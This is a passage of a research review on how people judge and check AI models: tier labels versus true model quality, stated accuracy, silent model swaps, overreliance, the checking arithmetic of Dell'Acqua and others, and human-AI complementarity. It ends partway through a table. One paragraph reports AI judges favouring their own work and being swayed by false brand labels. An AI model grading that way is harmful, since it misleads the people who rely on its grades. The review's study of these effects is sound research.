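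After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen. Ratings also fell slightly among people who had read an accurate description, perhaps because even that had led them to expect too much. Morabito and colleagues say that the gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed but did not close. They do not report how large the remaining gap was, or test whether it was larger than chance would produce. Their conclusion that people still rate "the pitch, not the product" after using a model depends on that gap, so the omission is serious.

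The quality of participants' work depended more clearly on the model they actually used than on how it was described. GPT-5 graded all the submissions. Each step up in true tier raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), a clearer benefit than the consultants in Merali's experiment got from better models. Each step in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised the grade by 0.14 standard deviations. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.276), but the interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.38, so a fairly large effect is still possible. The true tier made no clear difference to the pictures, because the image model DALL-E 3 drew all of them.

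### Did the real model change people's minds?

Morabito and colleagues describe the two groups as updating towards reality, which suggests that people noticed how good their model was. But their first impressions, based on a few lines of text, may instead have faded during half an hour of work, regardless of the model's quality. That would make people who had read about a top-tier model less enthusiastic and people who had read about a basic one more enthusiastic, even if none of them could tell the models apart.

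The published analysis can't separate these explanations. Let *s* be the true tier and *d* the described tier. Morabito and colleagues measured how far the description missed, *s* − *d*, and estimated its effect on the change in people's ratings while holding the true tier constant. Their equation has this form:

change in rating = *a* + *b*(*s* − *d*) + *cs*

Rearranging it gives:

change in rating = *a* + (*b* + *c*)*s* − *bd*

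So *b*, the effect they report, measures only how much the described tier mattered. The effect of the real model is *b* + *c*, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives *c*. A more direct test would compare, among people who read that they had a top-tier model, those who really had one with those who had a middle or bottom one. If their ratings after use differed, people could tell the models apart. The experiment has the data for this comparison, but each of the three groups has only 18 people, so it would reveal only a large difference.

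The paper's title therefore claims more than the results support. Showing that impressions depend more on expectations than on the model would require comparing how much each affects people's final ratings.

Similar doubts apply to their findings about how people worked. On the task with the letters, oversold participants sent more, shorter messages with less time between them. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and built more on the model's earlier suggestions. Oversold participants also submitted text closer to the model's wording, with a similarity score of 0.32 compared with 0.17 for undersold participants. This looks like overreliance caused by an inflated description.

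But the groups also had different models. The design could not oversell a top-tier model or undersell a bottom-tier one, so two thirds of the oversold group used a bottom-tier model and two thirds of the undersold group used a top-tier one. Someone using GPT-3.5 may send one short request after another because its jokes are bad, however the model was described. Comparing the groups' average behaviour does not separate this from the effect of the description.

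Morabito and colleagues also looked for what predicted the change in people's ratings. Grades did not predict it, with correlations of −0.01 for the change in usefulness ratings and 0.11 for the change in intelligence ratings. The changes correlated much more strongly with whether people said the model had met their expectations (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence) and whether they had become more confident in their ability to do the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36).

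The researchers take this as evidence that experience, not output quality, changes impressions. But people who say a model exceeded their expectations are close to saying that their opinion of it improved. Confidence is a more distinct measure, but the same person reports it in the same session, and someone who enjoyed the tasks may give higher ratings on every question.

The grades are noisy, which would weaken their correlation with anything. On a sample that human raters also scored, GPT-5's grades had an average correlation of 0.30 with the human scores, and the human raters agreed with one another about as weakly. For work done with the GPT models, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The grades were good enough to detect a difference between tiers across 162 people, but less suited to showing whether each person's opinion depended on the quality of their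 work.

The paper's account of the procedure places the first questionnaire before the page describing the model, but the rest of the paper treats the answers as effects of that page. If people answered first, the initial gap between groups could only come from chance differences in who was in each group, and such gaps tend to shrink when measured again. The stated order is probably a mistake in the write-up, because chance would produce a gap in intelligence ratings as large as the one between the oversold and undersold groups in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

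The study also has more ordinary limits. Each person took part in only one session, and the tasks always came in the same order, with the letters last. The largest differences appeared on the letters, either because that task was the most open-ended or because people had been using the model for longest by then. The researchers also ran many tests without adjusting their p-values. They argue that this is acceptable because their main results appear on two separate questionnaires. That argument is reasonable for the strongest results but less so for those near the usual 5% threshold.

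### When people can see a score

An older series of experiments shows more clearly how people weigh a model's label against their own experience with it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates had wanted to meet again. For each date, people made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The models were simple prediction programs, much narrower than today's chatbots.

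In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others got no figure. The model made the same predictions for every group. People who had read a high figure switched to the model's answer more often and reported more trust in it. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Before this feedback, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. Afterwards it still explained 1.4%. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

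The second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's real performance. Participants were told that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. When it got all of the first 20 predictions right, people who had been told 90% still followed it more often than people who had been told 60%. When it got only 55% right, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy could matter even after such a poor performance if the two figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

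The third experiment also directly tested the effect of the model's real performance. People first used a model that was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time, and then all saw the same predictions for the remaining dates. Those who had seen a better score followed the model more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. In the first two experiments, people also seemed to compare the model's score with their own. They trusted it more after learning that it had scored higher than they had, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy.

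These results show that people respond to clearly presented evidence about a model, but not that they can judge accuracy by watching a model work. Participants never learned which individual predictions were right. They saw what Yin and colleagues call observed accuracy as a percentage on a screen, so it was in effect a second, more believable label. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal or medical information usually gets no such score.

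*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a follow-up using the same speed dates, also showed people how confident the model was in each prediction. This changed how likely people thought the prediction was to be correct, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed it or how much they said they trusted the model. Stated accuracy and observed accuracy affected all three. People thus relied more on what they knew of the model's overall accuracy than on its confidence in a particular prediction.

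Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may put too much weight on a score from a small number of cases. A simple calculation shows that even 20 cases can mislead. If someone tries two models on 20 questions each and judges every answer accurately, a model that is right 70% of the time will do at least as well as one that is right 90% of the time in about 7% of such trials. If the weaker model is right 85% of the time, that rises to about 41%. Two neighbouring tiers can easily be this close on everyday questions. Many users would then find no difference, or prefer the weaker model, even if they judged every answer accurately.

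### Placebo effects, brand names and prices

Believing that an AI is helping can change how people rate their own work. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two online experiments with a sham system. In the first, people read that an AI would adapt to their errors, that it would adapt to signals from their body, or that they would get no support. Both descriptions of an AI raised people's expectations. In the second, each person worked with and without the supposed AI. People thought they performed better with it, but their error rates did not change significantly. Morabito and colleagues later found a similar effect on opinions but not on the work.

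*AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports a different result. Its participants performed better and responded faster when they believed they had an AI, even when the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. The AI was fake here too. A negative description therefore doesn't always cancel the benefit of thinking help is available, and people who know they have the basic model may still work more confidently because they think they have help. However, neither study compared descriptions of a better and a worse model of the same kind, so they are better evidence about the effect of the word "AI" than about the effect of a tier's name.

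*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested the effect of brand names, but on AI judges rather than users. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assessed their own and one another's writing with no labels, true labels or false ones. With no labels, each showed a mild preference for its own work. False labels shifted the scores the most. In one round, the highest score went to ChatGPT's text under Claude's name, which Gemini preferred 60.7% of the time. Many studies of users rely on an AI to grade people's work, and if the grader can see which model someone used, the grades may partly reflect the brand.

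None of these experiments varied the price. Price could affect people's judgments separately from the name or description, since they may assume that a model costing several times as much is better, or may judge it more harshly because they paid for it. Researchers could test which happens by showing different prices for the same model, just as Morabito and colleagues showed different names.

### When the model changes but the name does not

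A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so users have only the results to tell them that something changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people can notice such a change in face recognition in *What Lies Beneath?*. Their 252 participants tried to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. For each portrait, Microsoft software searched a database for similar faces, and participants looked through the results for the same person.

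Each participant did eight searches, and each search randomly used either a model from 2017 or one from 2021. In the researchers' own tests, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one found 54%. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

| Participant's answer | Model had changed | Model was the same |
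|---|---|---|
| "Different" | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| "Same" | 43.0% | 38.4% |

Participants answered 48.9% of the comparisons correctly. The table suggests that they tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed, and they gave that answer slightly more often when it had not. This is a simpler explanation than that of Mohanty and colleagues, who describe participants as better at spotting a change than at recognising that nothing had changed. The figures also imply that the model changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so answering "different" every time would have produced a higher score.

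The number of results was an obvious clue, but it did not significantly affect participants' answers. The newer model returned 20 results per search on average and the older one 378, and the screen showed the number for both searches while participants compared them. Differences in speed had no significant effect either, although the researchers slowed some searches to 12 seconds. Participants relied on how accurate each search had seemed.

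That impression was a poor guide to whether the model had changed, because it depended heavily on the portrait. Accuracy ratings, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose by about 24 points for each match that participants believed they had found. Some of the people portrayed had no other photo in the database, so even a perfect model would have found no match and could have seemed inaccurate. One participant thought the model had changed because a search seemed to give more weight to ethnic features, but the model was the same.

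Even so, participants on average rated the newer model as more accurate, without knowing which searches had used it. Both findings can be true because small differences in how well searches went produce a clear difference in average ratings across 2,016 searches, while one person comparing two searches sees mostly chance variation. Similarly, many people with Haiku in Anthropic's market may have been a little less satisfied, without any of them being able to tell that they had the weaker model.

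Mohanty and colleagues also studied people with more experience than eight searches. They followed ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, for two weeks after it had added a newer model. Although these users knew about the change and could switch between the old and new models, they formed conflicting theories of how the two differed.

Outside experiments, the main evidence that users notice such changes is their complaints. Mohanty and colleagues mention programmers on Reddit who thought that suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had changed, and a backlash among users of the chatbot Replika after updates altered the way it talked. A change in personality may be easier to notice than a change in accuracy, because it shows in every reply and users can see it without knowing the right answer. Dangerous failures are also hard to miss.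 In September 2023, after Tesla released a new test version of its driving software, one car suddenly swerved towards the median at high speed. Other drivers reported similar problems, but there was widespread confusion about what had changed.

Complaints alone cannot show how often users are right, because they leave out the people who noticed nothing and the changes that nobody complained about. Imagine that a company changes its model before one session in ten, and that users judge as Mohanty and colleagues' participants did in the experiment. When a user says the model has changed, the chance that it has is about 9%, no better than the 10% chance before the user said anything. A company that wanted to know whether an update had made its product worse would learn more by asking users to rate individual results and comparing the average ratings before and after the update.

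## Do people check a stronger model less, and can that cancel its advantage?

People who know a model is better have good reason to check its work less. In theory, they could check so little that they end up with more mistakes than they would with a weaker model. A well-known experiment with recruiters is often cited as proof of this, but it provides only weak evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions. There is stronger evidence that people lose part of a better model's advantage, often by rejecting correct answers rather than by failing to check.

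### When can less checking reverse the ranking?

Suppose people check some of a model's answers, correct the errors they find, and never spoil a right answer. Then

final error = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught)

where the share of errors caught refers only to the answers they check.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 92% |
| Share of answers checked | 80% | 10% |
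| Errors caught when people check | 70% | 70% |
| Final error | 6.6% | 7.4% |

Users of the weaker model end up with slightly fewer errors, but only because users of the stronger model check so much less. If the stronger model's users checked just over a quarter of its answers, they would have fewer errors than the weaker model's users. People who check nothing end up with the model's own error rate, so if the stronger model erred less than 6.6% of the time, its users would have fewer errors even if they checked nothing.

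Users of a weaker model can end up with fewer errors than users of a stronger one only if they correct a larger share of the weaker model's errors than the stronger model avoids. On Amazon's software tasks, for example, Ergo failed 34.6% of the time and Opus 14.7%, so Opus had about 58% fewer failures. Ergo's users would have to correct more than about 58% of its failures to do better than people who used Opus and checked nothing.

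The assumption that checking never makes a right answer wrong matters a lot. Suppose people wrongly change 5% of the right answers they check. The final error rises to 10% with the weaker model but only to 7.9% with the stronger one, because users of the weaker model check far more answers. In this example, the stronger model has the lower final error if people wrongly change more than about 1.4% of the right answers they check.

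*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that allows for both kinds of mistake. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *m* the model's, and let *o* and *u* again stand for overreliance and underreliance. If each question has two possible answers and the errors are independent,

final accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *o*) + (1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *u*)

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and uses a model that is right 85% of the time. If overreliance and underreliance are both 40%, the person is right 81% of the time with the model's help. With a model that is right 92% of the time, and nothing else changed, that rises to 84%. If the person also starts accepting 90% of the model's advice, right or wrong, it rises to 90%. Less scrutiny helps here because the person's own judgment is so much worse than the model's. It lowers accuracy only when the person's checks would have fixed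 more answers than they spoiled.

### Why might a sensible checker let more errors through?

The best-known theory of how a better AI could lead to worse decisions comes from Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good, which is true with probability *p*. A machine provides a signal *s* between 0 and 1. For good candidates the signal has density *as*^(*a*−1), so high values are more common, and for bad ones it has density *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1), so low values are. The number *a* is the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal carries no information, and as *a* grows it becomes nearly perfect. After seeing the signal, the recruiter's estimate that the candidate is good (the posterior) is

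posterior = *ps*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*ps*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter gains 1 from a right decision and 0 from a wrong one, and can learn the truth for certain through effort that reduces the payoff by *C*. Effort is worthwhile only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the machine.

Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1, so the recruiter follows the machine whenever its signal makes one decision at least 90% likely to be right. This happens when *s* is below a threshold *t* or above 1 − *t*, where

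*t* = *r* ÷ (1 + *r*) and *r* = (1/9)^(1/(*a*−1))

The remaining errors occur when a good candidate has a signal below *t* or a bad candidate has a signal above 1 − *t*. These errors make up a share *t*^*a* of all decisions.

| Precision *a* | Machine's own error | Cases where the recruiter makes an effort | Final error | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.4% | 98% | 0.13% | 0.901 |
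| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.910 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.56% | 0.944 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.66% | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.999 |

When precision rises from 2 to 3, the machine makes half as many errors, but the recruiter makes an effort about half as often, and the final error rate rises by more than half. The recruiter's payoff still rises from 0.910 to 0.944 because the saved effort outweighs the lost accuracy. An employer who cares only about hiring the right people is worse off. The problem arises because the recruiter and employer want different things, not because the recruiter is lazy or misjudges the machine.

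The harm in this example is small. The final error never exceeds about 1.6% and is always far below the machine's own, because a person who makes an effort always finds the truth. Dell'Acqua assumes this for simplicity and expects the main result to hold without it. But the assumption also implies that distrusting the machine can only improve decisions, since distrust leads people to make an effort more often. Dell'Acqua notes that this would no longer hold if the machine were more accurate than the person.

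Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that takes time and reaches a different conclusion. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. A worker who knows the model's error rate and wants to minimise total time should check until about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. This takes about 14 minutes per draft if the model is wrong in 15% of drafts, and about 11 if it is wrong in 8%. The better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, unless its own error rate is below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

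So even a well-informed worker may lose all of a better model's accuracy advantage by checking less, while saving time. To end up with more errors than before, the worker usually has to misjudge the model's error rate. Suppose the worker believes that the 8% model errs in only 0.8% of drafts. That is below the threshold, so the worker stops checking and 8% of drafts go out wrong, nearly ten times as many as with the 15% model and careful checking. Including the effect of the missed errors, this wastes about 31 minutes per draft. Someone who instead overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only about 7 minutes.

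These results change if the worker stops at the first error found. Slightly more errors then escape with a better model (0.84% at a 2% error rate, against 0.60% at 30%). Lijo tested overtrust in an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When told a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure instead of none. The reviewer was a single model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the test is weak evidence about people.

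The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing instead of checking a little less. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds a similar jump in theory, where a worker's best level of checking can drop suddenly to zero when checking becomes slightly less reliable. The fall from 80% to 10% in the opening example may therefore be less extreme than it looks.

Employers can pay people to keep checking, but the payment needed rises as models improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a worker values the effort of a check at $1, a check catches 70% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the model errs 15% of the time, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 10.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $9.52 to make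 checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 8% it must be at least $17.86, and at 1% it must be about $143. With a reliable model, the employer also pays the bonus on nearly every answer, since nearly all are right. Bastani and Cachon conclude that some organisations might rationally choose a less reliable AI, or use a reliable one without checks and accept its occasional failures.

### What happened when recruiters got a better AI?

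Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's real score.

The recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The 85% version was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the 75% version combined two mediocre ones. These were prediction programs, not language models. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They did the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and they learned after each one whether they had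 been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Recruiters had | AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| The 75% AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| The 85% AI | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| The perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

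(The figures for recruiters with AI add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the results without AI.)

Recruiters with the 75% AI did one percentage point better than those with the 85% AI, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 95% interval runs from about 4 points in favour of the weaker AI to 2 points in favour of the stronger one, so the experiment did not establish that the stronger AI led to worse decisions. But it did find that very little of the stronger AI's 10-point advantage carried over to recruiters' decisions. Even at the end of the interval that favours the stronger AI, only about a fifth did.

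The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions rests on another measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Right decisions score from 6 to 10, rising with confidence, and wrong ones score from 1 to 5, falling with confidence. The average score without AI was 7.08. The 75% AI raised it by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.08 (p = 0.06 for the difference, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and early performance). Dell'Acqua planned both measures in advance rather than choosing this one for its result. But recruiters who spent longer on each application could have scored higher just by being more confident in the decisions they got right.

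The evidence on effort is stronger, though it does not clearly show that the better AI made people work less. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. Those with the 75% AI spent 10 seconds (50%) longer, so the weaker AI apparently made people work harder. Clicks, which Dell'Acqua also used to measure effort, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

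Recruiters with the stronger AIs were less accurate than the AIs alone because they relied on them too little, rather than too much. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better by following every recommendation. For every 100 applications, their changes spoiled about 11 more decisions than they fixed. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but still overruled it in about 15% of cases. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent an extra 10 seconds per application and ended up about as accurate as their AI was alone.

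This also means the experiment does not really test Dell'Acqua's model. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but recruiters working alone in the experiment were right 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI.

The figures on how often recruiters followed the AI are also puzzling. Recruiters followed the 85%-accurate AI in 74% of cases and the 75%-accurate AI in 53%. If following means making the same decision as the AI, the 53% figure implies that they corrected about 24 of the 25 errors the weaker AI made per 100 applications, and rejected almost as many of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time when working alone. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time without seeing its recommendations.

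Dell'Acqua uses a further analysis to argue that accuracy fell because people followed the better AI more often. The analysis essentially divides the difference in accuracy between the two groups by the difference in how often they followed the AI, so it provides no separate evidence. It also assumes that the type of AI affected accuracy only through how often people followed it, although one AI gave better recommendations than the other.

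The weaker AI mainly helped the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring. The 75%-accurate AI raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, and the 85%-accurate AI raised it by 1.0. For the other recruiters, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than the others did (10.9 points against 16.8) because they overruled it more often. This fits Dell'Acqua's explanation that experts keep using their own judgment, which helps with a poor AI but hurts with a perfect one. But the groups were small, Dell'Acqua does not test whether they differed significantly, and recruiters rated their own experience after finishing the task.

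The descriptions of the AIs also differed in wording, as Collins notes. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". The more enthusiastic wording may have affected them as much as the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

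Retellings tend to leave these problems out. Recruiters with the better AI did slightly, though not significantly, better on both measures than those with no AI, but Collins quotes *Co-Intelligence*, a popular book by Ethan Mollick, as saying they made worse decisions. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from Dell'Acqua's own HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and does not mention that the difference in decisions was one percentage point. It does explain that Dell'Acqua recommends systems that keep people involved where they can add something, not worse AI.

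### Complacency with reliable machines

The worry that reliable machines make people inattentive is much older than language models. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need to do it. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed complacency to where people direct their attention. People are most likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot of other work.

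People have more opportunity to become complacent with a stronger model, because they go longer without seeing an error. If errors occur independently, a model that is right 85% of the time has a 4% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. The chance rises to 19% at 92% accuracy and 82% at 99%. A user who has seen 20 right answers may conclude, often correctly, that checking is a waste of time.

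Some users of current AI agents say they check the work less when the agent seems to be doing well. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others reported watching videos while an agent worked, or reading its code only if something broke. Some did this deliberately on unimportant tasks, which is a reasonable use of their time. Others realised only later that they had not been paying attention.

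Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

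Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that longer checks find more errors. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

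This is good evidence that people miss errors when nothing draws attention to them. It is weaker evidence that the agent's reliability caused them to miss errors, because its code was faulty in two thirds of the tasks and there was no comparison with a more or less reliable agent. People caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, which is one sign of complacency.

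If programmers catch only 39% of a weaker agent's hidden defects, a stronger agent that makes more than 39% fewer of them will lead to better code even if nobody checks it. Poor checking is a serious problem, but it makes the weaker model less likely to lead to better code than the stronger one, because checking then removes fewer of the weaker model's defects.

### Do people and AI together do worse than AI alone?

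The recruiters' failure to match the 85% AI is typical of experiments that pair people with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier with Merali's consultants, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

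The losses came mainly from tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as whether an image shows a disease. On these tasks, people working with AI performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, they performed 0.19 standard deviations better. That gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss on decision tasks. Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

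Who was better alone mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same kind of AI, with the same accuracy, helped people with different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The people identifying birds, who were experts or at least competent amateurs, could correct the AI's mistakes, while people judging hotel reviews often could not tell a mistake from a good answer.

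People often make a better AI's results worse, but the losses don't mean that they would do better with a worse AI. When the AI was better than the people it helped, it raised their performance by 0.74 standard deviations, more than the average gain. In the hotel review task, people gained 14 of the 18 points they would have gained by following the AI every time. The analysis compares different tasks and systems, so it cannot establish what would happen if the same people switched to a better model for the same task.

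Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and later results are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss relative to the better partner in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that keeps adding new studies, again finds a loss. People with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner across 171 results, but 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone across 1,955 results. Results vary widely between studies, so neither average predicts the result for a particular job well.

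As models improve, they also make fewer errors that people can correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, while the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which is about 29% of the model's errors. Using confidence ratings to decide whose answer to accept raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

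Xu and colleagues also tried giving people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. If attentive people can correct only about three in ten of a model's errors, inattention lowers accuracy only a little compared with how much a better model raises it by making fewer errors.

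### Does the stronger language model still win?

Recent experiments with language models test parts of the argument, but they do not repeat Dell'Acqua's design, in which people know whether they have a better or worse AI.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that a weaker model keeps people alert, as reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The researchers gave people Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the score with AI only to 16%. People either did not notice how poor the model was or did not act on it, so its unreliability did not protect them from its errors.

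People also rely more on a better model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. But without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Reliance also started high and fell when people saw errors, instead of growing as the assistant proved reliable.

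These results suggest that people check a better model less only if they know it is better, and in ordinary use they often don't know. Many people also seem to check little from the start. If they check a weak model as little as a strong one, nearly all of the strong model's advantage in accuracy carries over to their work.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how large this advantage could be. It multiplies how often a model gives a wrong answer in confident language by how often people rely on such language. The resulting risk is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because this prediction combines two separate measurements instead of observing people using both models, it would not capture any tendency to be less careful with GPT-4o. But that tendency would have to be very strong to cancel a fourfold difference.

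Even when an AI is good, people lose much of its benefit by relying on it too little. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. Working alone, every worker was less accurate than the AI. All of them improved with its help, but only 24.7% matched or beat its accuracy. That share fell to 18.5% when an HR specialist could see how much they relied on the AI. In a related experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), workers whose reliance was visible followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, apparently replacing its advice with their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time. They took no longer to decide, so more careful checking was not the reason. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found underreliance to be more common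 than overreliance across human-AI systems.

People can also use a capable assistant well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases that a plaintiff may win because the defendant did not respond. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, and people who used it were generally more accurate than either the assistant or people working alone. They accepted some of its errors, but its correct advice improved their accuracy more than those errors reduced it. They checked each requirement separately, which probably made the assistant's answers easier to verify than a single overall verdict.

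The experiment by Morabito and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing that a model is good. Describing the same model as a higher tier raised people's grades slightly, though perhaps by chance. Grades should have clearly fallen if this knowledge made people careless enough to cancel a better model's advantage. Even the largest fall within the interval is only a quarter of what people gained from actually moving up to a better model. However, the tasks were creative and had few factual errors for a careless user to miss.

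## Can people predict where a stronger model will still fail?

Someone who cannot check every answer could still catch most of a model's errors by knowing where it tends to fail and checking those answers. People have a rough idea, because the questions they find hard are often harder for language models too. But models also fail on questions that look easy, and people are poor at telling which answers are wrong. An influential study concludes that people can misjudge a stronger model's limits so badly that they get worse results with it than with a weaker one. This is possible in theory, but the study provides little evidence that it happens.

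### How can a better model do worse?

Researchers choose the questions in most tests of a model, but in ordinary use people choose them based on what they think the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people form these beliefs. A person who sees a model answer one question infers how it would do on others. Vafa and colleagues call the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. It takes two questions and the model's answer to one of them, and returns the person's belief that the model will get the other one right.

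They give an example with two models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, and the first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. After trying each model, a user correctly decides to give the first one only arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all three kinds of maths. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

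| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
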